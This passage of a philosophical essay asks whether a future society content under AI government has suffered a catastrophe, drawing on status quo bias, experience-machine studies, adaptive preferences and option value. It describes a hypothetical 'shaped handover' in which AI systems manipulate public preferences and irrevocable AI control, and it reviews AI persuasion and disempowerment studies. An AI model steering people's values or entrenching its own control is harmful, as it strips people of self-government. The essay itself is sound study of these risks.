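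The test is hard to apply to another measure of control, the share of government decisions that humans make rather than machines. Until recently this share was close to 100 percent, so there was almost no room for the opposite change, an increase. A value at the end of a scale can also be the best one without coincidence, if more is always better. The critic can reply that humans made all the decisions only because no machine could, and that nobody had compared the alternatives. That is a good reason to ask for an argument in favor of human decisions, but it isn't evidence that people who prefer them are biased.

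Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test has limits even in the debate for which Bostrom and Ord designed it. Clarke thinks they need to modify their description of the test and clarify what burden of proof it imposes. He also thinks that people can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. The test fits human control less well than it fits intelligence. We can easily imagine raising or lowering intelligence a little, but with human control the answer depends on which kind of control we measure.

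### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offer a second test, which they illustrate with a story about a poisoned water supply. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear from the water, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the accident unless they poison it again. Doing that would be absurd. But once the chemical is gone, people are in the same position as if they had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so the therapy would have been good even if the accident had never happened.

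The double reversal test starts with someone who thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad overall. We imagine that a natural cause is about to push the parameter up or down, and ask whether people should intervene to keep it where it is. If so, we imagine that the natural cause is later disappearing, and ask whether they should now undo their intervention. If not, there is a strong prima facie case for making the intervention even if the natural cause had never appeared. Bostrom and Ord think this answers all four defenses, because anyone who decides against undoing the intervention has already taken risk, transition costs and the rest into account.

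A version for human control might begin with an epidemic that leaves a country with too few trained officials, so parliament has to make thousands of technical decisions that officials used to make. To keep its workload the same, parliament hands the drafting and approval of budgets to AI systems. Twenty years later there are enough officials again, and they take back their old work. If the AI systems continue to draft and approve budgets, parliament will decide less than it did before the epidemic.

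Someone who would leave the budgets with the AI systems at this point has a strong reason to think that handing them over would have been good even without an epidemic. But a defender of self-government can say that parliament should take the budgets back. Parliaments have often ended emergency arrangements once the emergency was over, so this isn't absurd in the way that poisoning the water is. The poison story works because everyone agrees that brain damage is bad, but people disagree about whether it is bad for a parliament to decide less.

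A similar story supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a long series of natural disasters forces a government to rule by decree, and the country sets up a citizens' assembly with binding powers to make up for the lost influence. Once the disasters stop, many people would want to keep the assembly. By the same reasoning, they should think that citizens have too little control today. Both stories assume that people could reverse the intervention. If the AI systems could not be removed from the budget process, the second question would have no practical meaning, and the case would no longer be comparable to the poisoned water.

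### Experience machines

The reversal tests are a way to look for bias by reasoning. Philosophers have also run experiments on a closely related judgement, that a life can lack something important even if the person never feels the lack. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that would give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe they were making friends or writing a great novel. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism.

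Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a 2010 study. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and apologizes because your brain was plugged into an experience machine by mistake, and your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told groups of students different things about the real lives waiting for them. 87 percent preferred to stay in the machine when the real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50 percent still did when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

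If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, we would expect many more to leave De Brigard's, at least when the real life on offer is in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. De Brigard (2025), a chapter in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, defends the same explanation and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

The study was small, with only 24 students reading the prison version. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, also points out that De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's scenario, so we can't tell exactly how much difference the reversal made. Reversing the story also makes the machine the status quo, so the bias remains but favors the machine instead of reality.

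Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 84 percent chose reality. The scenario that Weijers designed to reduce bias the most is about a stranger named Boris. He has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. About 55 percent of the 77 students who read this scenario said the machine would be best for him.

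The share in favor of the machine rose from 16 to about 55 percent, but status quo bias explains only part of the rise. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a set of slides for a later talk, divides the rise into steps. Removing irrelevant details while still asking people about their own lives added 16 points. Asking about a stranger added another 12, and making neither life the status quo added 12 more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused the machine also gave reasons that ignored some of Nozick's stipulations, such as a worry that it might break down.

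Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. A person can think reality is good for Boris in itself and still think so much extra pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results fit this explanation too, since far more students stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 (90 percent) chose reality.

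The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this result as badly flawed because Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. So most people seem to give some weight to living in reality. A forced choice between two equally happy lives can't show how much, since even a very slight preference would break the tie.

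Another philosopher, Basil Smith, questioned whether De Brigard had found a bias at all. People who left the machine would lose everyone they knew and have to start again, and it is rational to want to keep loved ones. Weijers's later experiment supports the idea that relationships matter a great deal. When 140 Americans considered a machine that would give them enhanced copies of their favorite people, 42 percent said they should accept it. Another 101 read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68 percent of them accepted.

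These studies give us good reason to distrust people's first reaction to an unfelt loss, especially their sense of how large the loss is. A large majority became a minority after changes to the story that should matter little to someone who puts reality first. Professional training doesn't seem to help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. A philosopher who feels sure that the example society is a catastrophe should not rely on that feeling alone.

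But the studies don't show that unfelt losses count for nothing. The example society also differs from an experience machine, because its citizens know who governs them, and their friends and children are real. In that respect their situation is closer to another case in the encyclopedia's survey, a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 53 percent of people favored the pill, compared with 29 percent for the machine. If people dislike the machine mainly because it cuts them off from the world, their dislike lends little support to the judgement about the example society, whether or not they are biased.

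A closer experiment would adapt the story of Boris. A woman has spent half her life in a country that governs itself and half in one that AI systems govern well. She has been equally happy and has friends in both, and must now settle in one for good. If most people told her to choose the self-governing country, status quo bias probably wouldn't explain their advice. But the advice would still be about what is best for one woman, and someone could give it without thinking that the other country had suffered a catastrophe.

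### Reasons to keep what exists

Preferring what already exists is not always a mistake. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a decorated mug or a large bar of chocolate and could then swap it for the other. About 90 percent kept what they had. This could be bias, but the students may also have become attached to their mugs, which is not irrational. Bostrom and Ord add that someone making an ethical judgement must do more than report what they happen to like.

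The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that attachments of this kind can be a response to real value. In his essay "Rescuing Conservatism", he argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. On this view, it would be a mistake to knock down a fine old library just to build a slightly better one. Cohen accepted that other reasons can outweigh this one. He was also a socialist, and did not think we have any reason to preserve existing injustices.

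In a 2015 article in the journal *Ethics*, Jacob Nebel uses this idea to argue that preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. He also argues that theories on which rational preferences depend only on a person's own attitudes can't plausibly count this preference as irrational. Xiao and colleagues review Nebel's explanation and others that treat the bias as rational, but doubt that such explanations alone can account for the experimental results. Cohen's reason, for example, hardly applies to municipal bonds that a student has only imagined inheriting.

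Cohen's argument applies much better to self-government. A country's parliament, its traditions of argument and its habit of settling things by vote may be valuable in Cohen's sense, which would give people reason to keep them even if something slightly better were available. This also answers the reversal test. If both more and less direct control would destroy valuable institutions, someone can oppose both changes without believing that the present amount of control is the best possible.

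But Cohen's argument gives little support for calling the handover a catastrophe. When people replace a fine library with a better one, they lose something, and the loss may be a reason not to do it, but nobody would compare it to the destruction of humanity's future. An existential catastrophe is mainly a loss of what could have existed later, whereas Cohen's reason concerns things that already exist. The same reason would later count against reversing the handover, because by the sixtieth year the example society will have valuable institutions and traditions that grew up under AI government. A conservative of Cohen's kind could consistently oppose the handover in the first decade and oppose reversing it in the sixtieth year.

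### Permanent bans on change

An attachment to the way things are can lead to an existential catastrophe. Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be one, because what humans could become might be very desirable. He also describes a form of permanent stagnation in which a stable global regime blocks further technological progress while humanity is still far below the highest level it could reach.

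Bostrom's reasoning also applies to government by AI, though he does not discuss it in these passages. Some ways of sharing decisions with AI systems might be much better than anything people have managed by themselves. If the present generation irreversibly banned them, all later generations would lose that improvement. Someone who objects to the example society because its loss of control is permanent should therefore also object to a permanent ban on giving up control.

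Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test to a similar question, how much influence each generation should have over the next. People who think it would be bad for parents to have more influence over what their children are like should ask whether it would be good for parents to have less. An irrevocable handover and an irrevocable ban would both give the present generation far more influence over its descendants than earlier generations had over theirs. Someone who rejects only one of them needs a reason other than that the other is closer to the way we live now.

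### Bias in the sixtieth year

A critic who attributes today's judgement to status quo bias has to attribute the citizens' contentment to it too. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 percent chose the service that the first group had.

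Neither group's satisfaction tells us much about which service was better. The same caution applies to people raised with control and people raised in dependence. All the psychological causes of status quo bias that Xiao and colleagues list would affect people in the example society. People tend to assume that whatever exists, and has existed for a long time, is good. They come to like what they see often and find reasons to support the arrangements they live under. Losses also matter more to them than equal gains, so a citizen might mind losing a little income more than she would enjoy gaining a vote that counted.

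The citizens would also have trouble with the reversal test. AI systems run their budgets and laws, but the citizens may still choose their own careers and marriages. If they think it would be worse either to hand over these choices too or to take back the budgets, they have to explain why their current amount of control is the right one. The EA Forum's *Reversal test* page mentions a related method, which is to imagine that the proposed change is already the status quo. A citizen could imagine that her parliament had always written the budgets and that someone now proposed to give them to AI systems permanently. If she would hesitate to agree, she may be content partly because AI control is already the status quo.

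Status quo bias alone probably can't explain why so few of the citizens object. Only three in a hundred want a say by the sixtieth year. If the classroom rule applied to them, fewer than four in a hundred would want one even if neither arrangement were the status quo. Living with an arrangement for decades may have a much stronger effect than reading a sentence in a questionnaire, but the citizens may also be right, or something other than habit may have shaped what they want.

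## Does it matter how the contentment came about?

The citizens of the example society may have learned not to want a say because they lost it. If so, people who call the handover a catastrophe can reply that this contentment is an effect of the loss and so can't prove that the loss was harmless.

But everyone's wants depend partly on what they can get, and we don't usually dismiss people's opinions for that reason. Anyone who makes this reply has to explain what is wrong with the citizens' contentment in particular.

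### The fox and the grapes

Elster (1983) gives the best-known explanation in *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In the chapter *Sour grapes*, Elster asks why we should judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants, if people adjust their wants to their options. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Yet someone who counts only satisfied wants would have to say that keeping them from him does him no harm.

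In the preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton raises two problems for the theory that we should simply satisfy people's desires. First, if desires adapted to everything, any policy would satisfy them, so they couldn't help us choose one. Second, the fox would have been better off if someone had given him the grapes, however well he coped without them. The second problem is hard to apply to the example society, because everyone agrees that grapes are good for a hungry fox, but people disagree about whether self-government is good for citizens who don't want it. The first applies easily, because if the citizens would have come to accept any arrangement, their acceptance of this one gives us little reason to favor it.

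Elster doesn't object to every change in what people want. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately learn to want less, which Elster calls character planning. In the fox's case, a blind drive changes his desires "behind his back".

The exact difference between these cases is hard to state. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, suggests that the fox's problem is covert influence, meaning an influence that could not explain a person's preference if the person knew about it. He points out that the difference can't just be that one process is conscious and the other isn't, since we don't consciously form most of our desires, including the desire for sleep.

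Colburn borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience members start to want ice cream and assume they want it because it is nice. If they find out about the advertisements, they may think of their own reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the craving. Either way, the advertisements no longer explain a sincere preference. The fox is in the same position, because he couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he realized his only reason was that he couldn't reach them.

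Colburn argues that covert influence is bad because it undermines autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. He admits that his argument won't persuade people who don't care about autonomy or who define it differently.

Luc Bovens's *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) argues that character planning differs from sour grapes in leaving a person with a coherent set of preferences. On that view, it would be a warning sign if a citizen of the example society insisted on having a say in her workplace, her choir and her children's school but didn't want one in her country, and could give no reason for the difference.

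### Two histories of the example society

The example leaves open how the society's citizens came to be content. In one possible history, the "debated handover", the country argues for years before ministers start to rely on AI systems. A few regions let the systems write their budgets while others carry on as before, and independent newspapers compare the results. Opponents make their case to large audiences. Voters then approve the change, knowing they will lose influence and that their interest in politics will probably fade.

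In the shaped handover, nobody holds such a debate. AI systems produce most of the news, drama and textbooks, and people get into the habit of asking an assistant what to think about a new law. The companies behind these systems want large audiences and satisfied users, and stories about bungling politicians are more popular than stories about people who enjoy public life. Most people lose interest in governing themselves before they notice that their votes have stopped mattering.

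In the sixtieth year of both histories, only three in a hundred people polled want a say. But the voters in the debated handover resemble Elster's character planners, because they foresaw how they would change and accepted it.

The shaped handover doesn't match the fable perfectly either. The fox stops wanting the grapes after he finds that he can't have them, whereas many of these citizens stop wanting a say while they still have one, and lose it because they no longer guard it. Elster's question still applies, because something shaped people's wants before they made the choice. Sour grapes in the strict sense would come later, when the remaining supporters of self-government saw that they had no chance and stopped wanting it.

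The debated handover has its own weakness, because the debate explains only the participants' contentment. A child born in the fiftieth year grows up under AI government in both histories. Unless her generation reopens the question, she is content because of her upbringing, and her grandparents' careful thought makes little difference to her.

### How AI could shape what people want

Kulveit and colleagues treat stories, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to remember them and pass them on. A custom that ruined the people who followed it usually disappeared along with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit weakens if AI systems also create culture, select it and pass it on.

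They describe several ways in which this could change what people want:

- Writing assistants already suggest phrases and influence people's taste, so they steer what people create.
- AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people get from other humans, which gives people a reason to spend time with them.
- AI systems could try out enormous numbers of messages and keep those that hold people's attention, including messages that exploit psychological weaknesses.
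- Culture could change too fast for people to develop defenses. It took decades for societies to become wary of spam and addictive social media.
- AI output can feed back into the data that companies use to train later systems. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, their writing became training data, and models from other companies now slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

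All of this could happen without anyone wanting a docile population. In the shaped handover, stories that made AI government look natural would only need to attract slightly larger audiences than other stories.

Jan Kulveit goes further in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, arguing that a vote is no protection if something has hijacked people's preferences. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Kulveit points out that the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle. He expects that disempowerment "will probably feel fine" because people will develop a culture that explains why it is good.

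One reader of the essay reasonably objected that most of the world's ideas have never needed the Xhosa to spread, yet more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. Another replied that ideas that don't depend on a group may neither help nor harm it. The prophecy also turned out to be false, so its believers could learn that they had been wrong. People in the example society may never make such a discovery, because the budgets there really are good.

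Kulveit's other essay on the subject, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, discusses why people might come to believe that AI should replace humanity. Many people who build AI systems know the arguments that their work is dangerous, but also want to think of themselves as good. Other people are sad that they may become obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. A theory that makes replacing humans seem heroic or inevitable relieves this discomfort, so Kulveit expects such theories to spread whether or not they are true.

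This is close to a theory of sour grapes for whole societies. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's view that the fox changes his mind as an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something he can't have. People who expect to lose control of their country can ease the pain in advance by deciding that control was never worth much.

### Conversations with Claude

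Nobody can observe the shaped handover, but researchers have looked for small-scale versions of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their two colleagues, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

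They define *situational* disempowerment as the extent to which people's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This differs from losing influence, since even a prisoner can count as empowered. The voters in the debated handover could be highly empowered in this sense while having no power over their government. But the definition does capture what might be wrong with how people come to be content in the shaped handover.

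Values are hard to observe in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had Claude models rate this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, a conversation would be rated severe if the user systematically left moral questions to the assistant. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe cases involving value judgements and actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

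Milder problems were much more common in some areas. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of problem, compared with about 5 percent for society and culture and below 1 percent for software development.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to conversations with signs that they had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made value judgements that were not their own, but those signs often included expressions of regret.

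These ratings affect how far contentment can count as evidence. Most of the users who came to hold false beliefs kept believing them without regret, so a satisfaction survey would have counted their conversations as successes. But users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts the assistant gave them, and the researchers accept that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who wants to defer and knows what that involves is closer to the people in the debated handover than to those in the shaped one.

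The study can't show how often conversations with AI change people's values. The researchers found no user in the main sample who had actually made an inauthentic value judgement, but they could have detected one only if the user recognized the problem in the same conversation. They looked at single conversations with one company's assistant and had no comparison group. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a fairly loose check because the scale has only four levels.

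### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can show more directly whether AI changes people's minds. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK had short conversations with AI models that argued for a position on a political issue. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 percent more than a written message from an AI did. One month later, 36 to 42 percent of the shift remained.

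AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior as well as attitudes. In one of the studies behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude competed with professional canvassers who had raised money for Save the Children. When people made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers.

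These experiments mostly concern open attempts to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is closer to Colburn's covert influence. An AI system spent eight weeks quietly trying to change people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers estimate that this would move about 1 percent of votes, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A single open conversation changed opinions ten times as much. The researchers suggest that the choice of model and instructions may partly explain the weak result.

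AI can also influence people when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested an AI model that was told to leave the final recommendation to the participant, in instructions that did not mention any values. Even so, a conversation of ten minutes or less made participants give more priority to self-focused values. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium, and it was temporary.

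Using AI can also make people want more of it. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI system became more likely to choose AI over a human the next time. But they made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last.

### From an opinion to a society's values

A wish for self-government is usually a deeper commitment than an opinion about basic income, and we can't estimate a change over sixty years by multiplying a change over eight weeks. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40 percent of any shift remains after each month. If the person has the same conversation every month, the total shift right after each one levels off at about 17 points, since 10 / (1 − 0.4) is about 16.7. On these assumptions, repetition adds only about 7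 points to the effect of the first conversation.

A few studies have followed people beyond one conversation. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) reported feeling closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and found it more useful. The same paper cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults said they used AI every day. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which neither the way people interacted with a chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the extra use caused them.

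The experiments also leave out generational change, which is the easiest way for a society's values to shift. In the shaped handover, AI systems only have to write the books and stories that children grow up with. They don't have to persuade adults to stop wanting a vote that counts, because the people who remember self-government eventually die. We can't learn from experiments on adults what those children would value, or what happens when everyone's surroundings change together and people no longer have friends, teachers and newspapers that might lead them back to their earlier values.

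There is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions for weeks, and some evidence that people like conversations in which they give up some of their judgement. There is no direct evidence that AI could make a whole society stop wanting to govern itself. The shaped handover is a plausible story about the future, but we shouldn't assume that any real contentment with AI would have come about this way.

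### Our attachment to freedom has causes too

The critic can apply the same argument to people today, who did not choose the culture that taught them to value freedom any more than the citizens of the shaped handover chose theirs. Kulveit and colleagues concede, in a footnote on how culture shapes people's wants, that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

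The critic can also point out that the same paper describes mass education and broad political participation partly as things states provided because they needed capable workers and motivated soldiers. If so, schools that taught children to value the vote existed partly because governments had a use for those children. It would be odd to call that origin healthy and then object when people lose interest in voting because governments no longer need them.

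Kulveit's theory about comforting ideas also applies to both sides. The belief that humans should stay in charge is flattering to humans. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* calls for "smart, viable pro-human ideologies", and one reader responded by condensing its arguments into slogans, including "Humans really do matter". Kulveit says that explaining why an idea spreads doesn't show that it is false, and offers separate arguments against replacing humanity. Someone who dismisses the citizens' contentment likewise needs an argument beyond an explanation of how it came about.

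One partial answer is that some people wanted self-government when they couldn't have it. The Chartists in Victorian Britain demanded votes for all men when most working men had none, so they clearly had not adjusted their wants to their options. But Elster also discusses people who want something *because* it is out of reach, so wanting what one lacks doesn't prove good judgement. The answer also doesn't cover most people in today's democracies, who have always had the vote.

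### Is the origin of a preference a red herring?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

Cases that support this are easy to find. Suppose a dancer injures her knee and can no longer perform. She takes a teaching job, comes to love it and gradually stops missing the stage. Her preferences have adapted to her options, perhaps without her noticing, but nobody would tell her that her love of teaching doesn't count. If we take her satisfaction seriously and discount Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay, we must be relying on something other than adaptation, such as the belief that unequal pay is unjust. In the example society, the equivalent would be a belief that people ought to govern themselves. But the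 two sides disagree about that belief, so the origin of the citizens' contentment seems to add nothing.

The origin of the contentment can still matter. We can ask whether the citizens would have been content even if AI government had been bad for them. If so, their contentment is no evidence that it is good for them, just as we learn nothing from reading a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, even on days when it is right. A preference formed by adaptation can pass this test. The dancer's probably does, because she would have left a teaching job that made her miserable.

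Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose we start out thinking AI government is equally likely to be good or bad for the citizens. In the debated handover, people compared results and could reject the change, so say they have a 90 percent chance of ending up content if it is good for them and a 30 percent chance if it is bad. Learning that they are content should raise our probability that it is good from 50 to 75 percent, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. In the shaped handover, say the chances are 95 percent if it is good and 90 percent if it is bad. Learning that those citizens are content should raise our probability only to about 51 percent.

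So if the loss would have made people content whether or not it was good for them, their contentment isn't evidence either way, and the probability in the shaped handover stays near 50 percent. To call the result a catastrophe, we would still need an independent reason to think that AI government is bad for people, or that manipulating a whole society out of its wishes is a terrible wrong whatever the consequences.

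### Applying the same tests to everyone

If all preferences have causes, a fair test has to apply to people today as well as to the citizens. Three tests seem reasonable: whether people would keep a preference if they knew what had influenced it (based on Colburn), whether they know the alternatives, and whether they would keep the preference if they had full information.

| Whose preference | Survives knowing the influences? | Knows the alternatives? | Survives full information? |
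|---|---|---|---|
| People today who want self-government | Probably, for many | Partly | Unknown |
| Voters in the debated handover | Yes | Yes | More likely than not |
| Adults in the shaped handover | Doubtful | Partly | Unknown |
| People born after either handover | Depends on their education | No | Unknown |

Many people today could learn that their school taught them to value democracy because the state needed soldiers, and still give good reasons for valuing it. But citizens in the shaped handover might also pass this test. Colburn objects only to influences that have to stay hidden to work, and a drama that makes politicians look foolish can be just as persuasive when viewers know why the studio made it. In the experiment on basic income, open persuasion worked much better than stealth. Looking for hidden influence would therefore catch deliberate manipulation but could miss a slow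 drift that nobody concealed. The citizens would also judge any influence by standards they had learned from the same books and dramas.

The two histories differ more clearly in how well people knew the alternatives. Voters in the debated handover have lived under self-government and seen AI government working in neighboring regions. Adults in the shaped handover remember self-government, but had no chance to compare it with AI government before the change. People today do only moderately well on this test, because they know about dictatorships and central banks but have never lived under capable AI government.

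Full information is the most demanding standard and the hardest to use. Someone has to decide which facts matter and how to present them, and in the shaped handover, the AI systems would decide. An outsider who took over could also end up persuading people while claiming to inform them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* suggests more modest questions about AI recommendations, including whether users understood a recommendation's purpose, considered real alternatives and could decline it. Researchers could ask citizens similar questions about a handover without guessing what a perfectly informed person would want.

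The voters in the debated handover do at least as well as people today on every one of these tests. Someone who uses the tests to dismiss contentment in the shaped handover therefore has to accept that those voters' choice is better evidence about the value of self-government than today's preference for keeping it. Kulveit seems willing to accept something like this. He writes that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover after reflection, and that this would be very different from a "handover to moloch", where "moloch" means destructive competition that nobody controls.

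The tests help the critic less with people born later, who do badly on them in both histories. Their contentment would mean much more if a few regions had kept self-government, with their own schools and newspapers, and anyone could move there. If hardly anyone moved, it would be hard to argue that people were content only because they knew nothing else. Without such regions, people whose wants AI has shaped may never take back control, even if they still can.

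## Do irreversibility and option value answer the objections?

A society that could take back control but never wants to is different from one that couldn't take it back if it tried. Someone who opposes an irrevocable handover might therefore try to answer all three objections without showing that self-government is good for its own sake. They would argue that later generations should be able to choose, without claiming to know what those generations should want.

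### People who can't and people who won't

In the example society's sixtieth year, only three people in a hundred want a say in the budgets and laws that AI systems control. The systems' authority could be either revocable or irrevocable. If it is revocable, a vote in parliament would end it. The systems would comply, and a college still trains a few hundred people a year to do the work. If it is irrevocable, the same vote would change nothing, perhaps because the systems run the ministries, banks and police under rules that nobody can amend.

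*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and permanently lack any realistic means to restore it. Dependence and temporary delegation are not enough. People can have influence without supervising every decision, but they need a practical ability to challenge decisions and change the arrangements. Citizens in the revocable form have that ability, even if they don't use it for a thousand years, so by this standard only those in the irrevocable form are permanently disempowered.

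Many cases fall in between. Suppose parliament keeps its legal right to the budget, but the college closed in the fortieth year and nobody alive knows how to run the tax system. The paper allows for such cases, in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them. Ten years of retraining would be expensive but possible. If rival states would overwhelm the country in that time, though, it may have no realistic way to regain control.

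In a looser sense, every loss is permanent, because time is linear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) to show how poorly people define irreversibility. A citizen who dies without ever having had a vote that counted will never get one, whatever parliament does later. But someone who spends her life under bad budgets because her country delayed a good handover won't get those years back either, so we can't object to handovers in particular on this ground.

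Some writers define permanence by what people are likely to do instead of what they can do. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, uses "lock-in" for a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. If the citizens' contentment is stable enough, this definition covers the revocable form too. But it would also cover a world that had abolished slavery so thoroughly that nobody would ever restore it, and few people would regret that. Someone who objects to the revocable form because people will never leave it therefore has to show that they are wrong to stay, which the appeal to irreversibility was supposed to make unnecessary.

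It is also hard to know that people will *never* want control back. Suppose each generation has a 5 percent chance of wanting it back, independently of the others. Over forty generations, or about a thousand years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. "Never" is likely only if something keeps each generation's chance close to zero. AI systems that shape what each generation wants might do this. If they did it so effectively that nobody could come to want control, people would arguably belong with those who can't take it back, because they would have no realistic way to restore control without first wanting it.

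### The asymmetry argument

If the present generation irrevocably hands control to AI, its grandchildren can't take it back, even if they would prefer to govern themselves. If it keeps control, they can still choose AI government later. A generation that doesn't know what its successors will want therefore has a reason to keep control for now.

People who work on extinction use a similar argument. Someone who doubts that humanity's future will be good might still want humanity to survive, because extinction is irreversible and survivors could still choose it later. The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* describes and criticizes this argument.

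The asymmetry argument answers much of each objection. Keeping a choice open for later people isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't require believing that they are badly off or have poor judgment. The argument also weakens the charge of imposing present values, since an irrevocable handover would restrict later generations more than continued human control would. A critic can reply that caring whether later generations can choose their government is itself a present value, and very close to valuing self-government. That is partly true, but people who would choose AI government also benefit from being able to choose among versions of it.

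The argument doesn't depend on status quo bias either, because it would support different choices if the status quo were different. Citizens in the revocable form who wanted to govern themselves again would have a reason not to destroy the AI systems if nobody could rebuild them. The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban on handovers.

However, the asymmetry counts only against irrevocable handovers. It also doesn't show how much an open choice is worth, and keeping a choice open usually means giving something up.

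### Option value

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, mainly because of decisions about forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop land when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Henry proved that the obvious method, replacing each uncertain benefit with its average and choosing the option with the highest total, leads to irreversible decisions more often than it should, even for people who don't mind risk.

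The method goes wrong because it doesn't account for what people will learn. If they leave the forest alone this year, they can decide again next year, when they will know more about its value, but they can't if they cut it down now.

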